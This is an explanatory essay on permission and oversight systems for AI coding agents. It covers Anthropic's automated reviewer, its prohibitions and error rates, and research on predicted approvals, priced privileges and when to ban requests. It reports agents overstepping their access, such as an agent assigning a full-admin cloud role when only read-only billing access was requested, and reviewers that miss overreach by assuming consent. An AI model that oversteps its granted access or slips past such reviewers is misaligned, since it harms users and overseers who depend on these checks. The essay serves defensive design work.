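The reviewer receives the user's messages, the project's written instructions and most of the agent's tool calls. Anthropic withholds the agent's explanations so that the agent cannot talk the reviewer into a bad decision, and withholds the contents of files and web pages because they may include planted instructions. A human approver usually has no such protection against a persuasive explanation.

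The reviewer model first gives a quick yes-or-no answer, with instructions to block when in doubt. If the answer is to block, the model reconsiders the case, this time reasoning through it. Anthropic tried an early version on 10,000 tool calls from its employees' sessions. The quick answer alone would have blocked 8.5% of the harmless calls, but the two stages together blocked only 0.4%.

According to Anthropic's *Configure auto mode*, the reviewer first applies hard prohibitions, which no instruction from the user can lift. Soft prohibitions cover actions such as releasing software to customers or force-pushing, which overwrites a repository's shared history. A soft prohibition can be lifted by a listed exception or by a user who asks for that exact action, for example with "force-push this branch" rather than "clean up the repo".

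In one incident at Anthropic, an employee asked for read-only access to billing information, and the agent tried to assign a role with full administrative control of the cloud account. The reviewer blocked the action because the role went far beyond the request. To catch this in an ordinary prompt, an approver would have had to know what the role allowed.

### What it never approves, and when it asks

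Auto mode has one built-in hard prohibition, against sending code or secrets to an outside destination without authority. A user who wants to do this has to leave auto mode or run the command themselves. Users and organisations can add other prohibitions.

Even a hard prohibition depends on a model recognising that a written rule applies. A user can also delete the built-in rule by accident, because a new list of hard prohibitions replaces the default list unless the user explicitly includes the defaults. Anthropic therefore recommends "deny" rules for anything that must never happen. These rules take effect before the call reaches the reviewer, and neither the reviewer nor the user's instructions can override them.

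A boundary the user types into the conversation, such as "don't push until I review", is weaker. The reviewer enforces it, but it can disappear when Claude Code shortens a long conversation and drops the message containing it.

After three blocks in a row or 20 in one session, auto mode pauses and Claude Code starts prompting the user again. Auto mode resumes once the user approves the pending action. Users can also open a list of recently blocked actions and retry one with their own approval. In an unattended session, no user is present to approve a blocked action, so it does not run and the agent continues with the rest of its work.

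Users in auto mode therefore see few prompts, which should help them pay attention. But Anthropic says repeated blocks usually mean the reviewer lacks information about the user's systems. If most of the prompts that follow these blocks are for harmless actions, users will learn to approve them without much thought.

### The evidence for automated review

In Anthropic's experiment with paid testers, the automated reviewer blocked 89% of the dangerous commands and the testers blocked 13.6%. The reviewer stopped 800 commands that testers approved, and testers stopped only six that the reviewer allowed. Requiring approval from both would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%, about half a percentage point more than the reviewer alone.

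The testers had little reason to be careful, so the comparison probably understates what careful developers can do. It also doesn't measure false alarms, so a reviewer that blocked every command would have scored 100%. The 0.4% figure gives some evidence about false alarms, but it comes from a different test and an earlier version of the reviewer.

An agent that oversteps while trying to help is harder to catch than a plainly dangerous command. Anthropic collected 52 real cases of this kind, and the early version of the reviewer missed about nine (17%). With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer identified the danger but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to. Outside testers who attacked later versions also got some harmful actions past them.

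Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, all from accounts that had agreed to share data. A model graded how much harm each session contained and whether the user had explicitly asked for it. Serious harm that the user had not requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

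These are shares of flagged sessions, so they depend on how many harmless sessions the safety systems flagged. Suppose each mode produced ten seriously harmful sessions, and the systems flagged 159 sessions in manual mode and 417 in auto mode. The shares would be 6.3% and 2.4%, even though the number of harmful sessions was the same. The flagged totals are invented, and Anthropic's article does not give the real ones.

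The users may have differed too. Auto mode was not yet the default, so most people using it had chosen it and may have given their agents different work. In manual mode, a standing rule may also have let some harmful commands run without a prompt, so the 6.3% may include harm that no approver had a chance to stop.

Automated review still looks clearly better than inattentive approval, but it is much less certain to be better than careful approval. Anthropic says its auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who checks every action carefully, and recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

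### Predicting what the user would decide

Auto mode applies much the same standards to everyone unless someone changes its settings. A system could instead learn what each user tends to allow. *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (2025) tests this idea on requests for personal data.

Each record of a past decision contains the user's instruction, the tool, the type of data and the answer. In one example, the instruction is to retrieve last year's tax filing, a tax tool requests the user's social security number, and the answer is to deny it. A language model reads several such records and predicts the answer to a new request. A second method, collaborative filtering, predicts it from what people with similar histories decided, much as a film service recommends films. The combined system uses the collaborative filtering prediction only when confidence in it is high.

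Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, cite an accuracy of 85.1% for predicting users' approvals in this way. Accuracy alone is a poor measure of protection. Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission prompts, so a program that always predicted "allow" would be 97% accurate there yet stop nothing. The useful measure is the share of a user's refusals that the system predicts.

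A system that accurately predicts people's decisions can also reproduce those they made while tired or hurried, a danger Salerno and colleagues warned of. Training the system on decisions made without time pressure would be safer, as would letting people correct its predictions later. Michael and Roesner found two proposed systems that learn from users' choices but give users no way to prevent or reverse that learning.

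Users' answers to broad requests are particularly hard to predict, because most users will have answered few of them. Knowing that a user has often let an agent read single files does little to help predict whether they want it to control 50 repositories. Prediction seems more useful for routine requests, where it could reduce the number of prompts and leave users more attention for the broad ones.

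### Why a person might still need to decide

Wang and colleagues argue that people have to stay involved because the instructions an agent receives often leave out what the user wants. "Fix this bug" leaves open whether the agent may change the database. Reading a system's password file might be reasonable during the repair on one computer and unacceptable on another. A more capable model can guess better, but it cannot recover a preference the user never expressed.

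They add that an automated reviewer is also a language model and can be fooled in some of the same ways as the agent. A rule that limits the agent to one folder requires no guesswork, because ordinary code can check whether each file is in that folder.

Wang and colleagues' third argument is that companies already rely on people. Of the 21 deployed agent systems they examined in April 2026, 15 asked for approval while the agent was working, 16 let users set boundaries and 14 let users write rules. They found none that used a model to check actions against the user's intent, but this is out of date because Claude Code's reviewer now does so by default. The other counts show what companies chose to build, which is weak evidence that it works. Wang and colleagues themselves describe current approval systems as broken, because users have to choose between constant interruptions and weak protection.

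The argument about missing intent is stronger, and Anthropic's tests support it, since the reviewer's most common mistake was to assume consent where there was none. But missing information is a reason to ask the user, and the question can come before the work starts instead of as a permission prompt in the middle of it. Wang and colleagues suggest that software should look for ambiguities before the agent starts. For the GitHub task, it could ask whether the agent may change anything or only read. At that point, the user is still thinking about the task and has no half-finished work to protect.

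A system that refers difficult cases to a person stops excessive actions only if the person refuses them, and people often approve them. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, participants approved 46% of the excessive actions that the model reviewer passed to them, ranging from 30% for a public post about the user's travels to 84% for a phone call to the airport.

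### The objection that automated review is opaque

Michael and Roesner criticise commercial agents for offering a choice between constant prompts and an automated reviewer that users can neither inspect nor control. In their clearest example, the Claude chatbot sometimes created an email draft without asking, even though the permission was set to "Needs approval". The browser's technical log showed that the software had marked the action as not requiring approval, but the user saw no notice. Users could prevent this only by blocking the tool entirely.

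Other products are more open about automated review. Codex has a visible setting for it, which was off by default when Michael and Roesner tested it. However, the setting applies to every tool in a session or to none. Users of Claude Code can switch auto mode off and print the full list of rules the reviewer follows.

However, the rules alone do not explain an individual decision. In most Claude Code sessions, the only reason now given for a block is the fixed phrase "Blocked by classifier", so the user cannot tell whether the agent asked for too much or the reviewer misunderstood the task. Approvals are even harder to examine, because the user may not notice that the reviewer allowed a harmful action until the damage appears.

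Hossain and colleagues propose that software block actions it can show to be violations and send uncertain cases to a person, with a statement of what evidence is missing. They tested the software alone on two small models. In 120 runs per model with planted instructions, it reduced the number of runs with completed unsafe actions from 52 to 6 for one model and from 58 to 7 for the other. Each model finished only four fewer harmless tasks out of 120.

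Many more harmless tasks failed, and only 76.7% succeeded, when the software had an incomplete record of the agent's actions and blocked every uncertain case. Some of the failed tasks could succeed if a person reviewed the uncertain cases, although nobody has tested how well people judge them. A broad request with an unclear purpose would be one such case, and a conspicuous prompt would be a natural way to present it.

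### Putting a price on authority

An agent could also face a rising cost as it acquires more access, so that software approves small increases and people decide on large ones. Parkinson and colleagues call this "elastic least privilege". It has four main parts:

- Baseline: the small set of permissions that the agent always holds, at no cost.
- Ceiling: combinations of access that the agent may never have, whatever it is willing to pay.
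- Lease: a time limit on every permission above the baseline. The agent can also give a permission back early.
- Budget: a supply of units that refills steadily and pays for the extra permissions, minute by minute. If it runs out, the agent returns to its baseline.

The owner also sets an outer limit on what the agent can buy. If a request is within that limit but over budget, the owner decides whether to approve it.

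The price depends on what a permission can do and on how close the session has come to a forbidden combination. Reading has a weight of 1, writing 3 and administering 9. Leaving aside a surcharge for repeated requests, the price is

cost per minute = (sum of the weights) × 1/(1 − φ)

where φ is the share of a forbidden combination that the session already contains, counting any permission the agent is about to receive. Suppose that an agent may never combine text from strangers, private data and a way to send information out or change things outside. One of the three gives φ = 1/3 and a multiplier of 1.5. Two give a multiplier of 3. With all three, φ would be 1 and the price infinite, so the system refuses.

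In an example from Parkinson and colleagues, an agent that can read public issues has to fix a failing build in a public repository. Strangers write the issues, so permission to read the code uses 1 × 1.5 = 1.5 units a minute. Permission to write as well adds an outside channel and raises the rate to (1 + 3) × 3 = 12 units a minute, so holding both permissions for 20 minutes would use 240 units.

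A more economical agent reads the code for six minutes to find the fault, which uses 9 units. It then holds both permissions for six minutes at 14 units a minute, including the surcharge, which uses 84. It gives up both permissions when it finishes. In total it has used 93 units and held write access for six minutes instead of 20. If it asked to read a private repository later in the same session, the ceiling would block the request, however many units the agent had left.

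The budget can also turn many small requests into one conspicuous request. In a second example, an agent is supposed to summarise public issues, but a planted instruction makes it ask for private repositories one after another. The first eight requests succeed, but the budget does not cover the ninth. The system combines that request and the next 21 into a single question, so the owner sees an agent asking for 22 private repositories to summarise public issues. The combined request is obviously excessive, although by then the agent has already had access to eight repositories without anyone being asked.

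All of this is untested. The figures come from a short simulation with settings chosen to illustrate the idea, and Parkinson and colleagues leave open whether agents would respond to the prices and whether owners would make better decisions. The experiment with privilege labels suggests that some agents would respond, though often by delaying a powerful choice instead of avoiding it. The ceiling and the budget would limit an agent that ignored the prices, as long as all its access passed through the system. But because a leak can take seconds, a time-based budget limits how much is exposed without limiting the harm that follows.

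The ceiling would also block some legitimate work. A developer who wants to move private code into a public repository needs the combination that the example forbids. Parkinson and colleagues would let the owner approve a one-time exception, which brings back the permission prompt for the riskiest requests.

### When a prompt is worth more than a ban

A ban prevents the harm from bad requests but also loses the benefit of good ones. A prompt keeps most of the benefit and lets some harm through. To compare them, let

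- *p* be the share of broad requests that are harmful
- *V* be the value of granting a good request
- *H* be the harm from granting a bad one
- *d* be the share of bad requests that approvers refuse
- *f* be the share of good requests that they refuse
- *c* be the cost of reviewing one request

If a ban has a value of zero, allowing broad requests with a prompt is better when

(1 − *p*)(1 − *f*)*V* > *p*(1 − *d*)*H* + *c*

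The left side is the value of the good requests that approvers grant, and the right side is the harm from the bad requests they miss plus the value of the time they spend.

Suppose that one broad request in 100 is harmful (*p* = 0.01), a bad grant does 200 times as much harm as a good one does good (*H* = 200, *V* = 1), and each review uses up a twentieth of a good grant's value (*c* = 0.05). These numbers are invented, but the refusal rates in the table come from the interface study by Hossain and colleagues.

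| Treatment | Bad requests refused (*d*) | Good requests refused (*f*) | Value of good grants | Harm and review cost | Net value per request |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 0 | 0 | 0.99 | 2.00 | −1.01 |
| Conventional prompt | 0.45 | 0.083 | 0.91 | 1.15 | −0.24 |
| Consequence view | 0.758 | 0.142 | 0.85 | 0.53 | +0.32 |
| Ban | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The company would do better to ban broad requests with the conventional prompt, but to allow them with the consequence view, which showed approvers what the pending action would lead to. The consequence view takes about twice as long to read, but doubling its review cost to 0.10 would not change the result.

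Whether to ban broad requests depends heavily on what share of them are harmful. With the other numbers unchanged, both the conventional prompt and the consequence view beat a ban if that share is below about 0.8%. Between about 0.8% and 1.6%, only the consequence view does. Above that, a ban is better than either. No one has published the share for real agents.

The refusal rates are also optimistic, because half of the requests in the study were bad, compared with one in 100 here, and people miss more bad requests when they are rare. The consequence view has to stop about 60% of bad requests to beat the ban. It stopped 76% in the study, so the ban would do better if approvers were moderately less attentive. If they caught only the 13.6% that Anthropic's testers did, the prompt would not be worthwhile even if they approved every good request.

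Automated review also does well in this calculation. An early version of Anthropic's reviewer stopped 83% of real cases of agents overstepping and blocked 0.4% of harmless calls. Assuming review adds no burden of its own, those rates give a net value of about +0.65, twice that of the consequence view. But most of the harmless calls were routine, and the reviewer would probably refuse a larger share of legitimate broad requests. It would still match the consequence view if it refused about a third of them. So a conspicuous prompt is hard to justify as a replacement for automated review where software can judge requests about this reliably, and is more useful for requests the software can't judge.

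### What happens when people evade a ban

The ban has a value of zero only if everyone obeys it. Suppose a quarter of users switch to bypass mode because the ban keeps stopping their work. About a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions began in bypass mode, although nobody knows how many of those users were reacting to a refusal.

Each broad request from these users now goes through without a check, at an average value of −1.01. Spread over all users, the ban's value becomes

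0.25 × (−1.01) + 0.75 × 0 ≈ −0.25

This is no better than the conventional prompt's −0.24. The true loss would be larger, because people in bypass mode also lose protection against dangerous requests that aren't broad.

Prompts can lead people to switch to bypass mode too. If a quarter of users switched to it under the consequence view, that design's value would fall from +0.32 to slightly below zero. A company therefore has to compare how many people switch under each design, as well as how the remaining users decide. A ban seems likely to make more of the people who regularly need broad access switch, because it leaves them no other way to continue.

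How easily users can avoid a ban also depends on where the company enforces it. Bypass mode turns off checks in the agent's own software, but it can't make GitHub accept a classic token that an organisation has blocked. In Claude Code, "deny" rules still work in bypass mode. Users can respond to bans like these by doing the work by hand or moving it to another account, but both take more effort than changing a setting.

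### Requests to refuse every time

Some harms are so large that hardly any permission prompt is good enough. If a bad grant does 10,000 times as much harm as a good one does good, the consequence view is better than a ban only when fewer than about one request in 3,000 is harmful. Publishing a company's customer records might be such a case, because nobody can undo it. Approvers would also be least attentive there, because they would see a bad request so rarely.

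An absolute prohibition does the least harm when legitimate uses are rare and the person can still act without the agent. Under Anthropic's rule against sending secrets externally, for example, the agent can't send them in auto mode, but the user can run the command personally. That takes a deliberate choice, so a tired click on "allow" isn't enough to send the secrets. The protection is weaker if the agent supplies the command and the user pastes it without reading.

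Banning the "repo" token completely would stop much ordinary work, because users often need to write code and GitHub sometimes offers nothing narrower. A company could instead forbid the agent from combining private repositories, text from strangers and a way to publish. It could allow the token for other tasks, with a conspicuous prompt and a short time limit. The token can't enforce this rule, so software between the agent and GitHub would have to track what the agent has read and block the forbidden combination.
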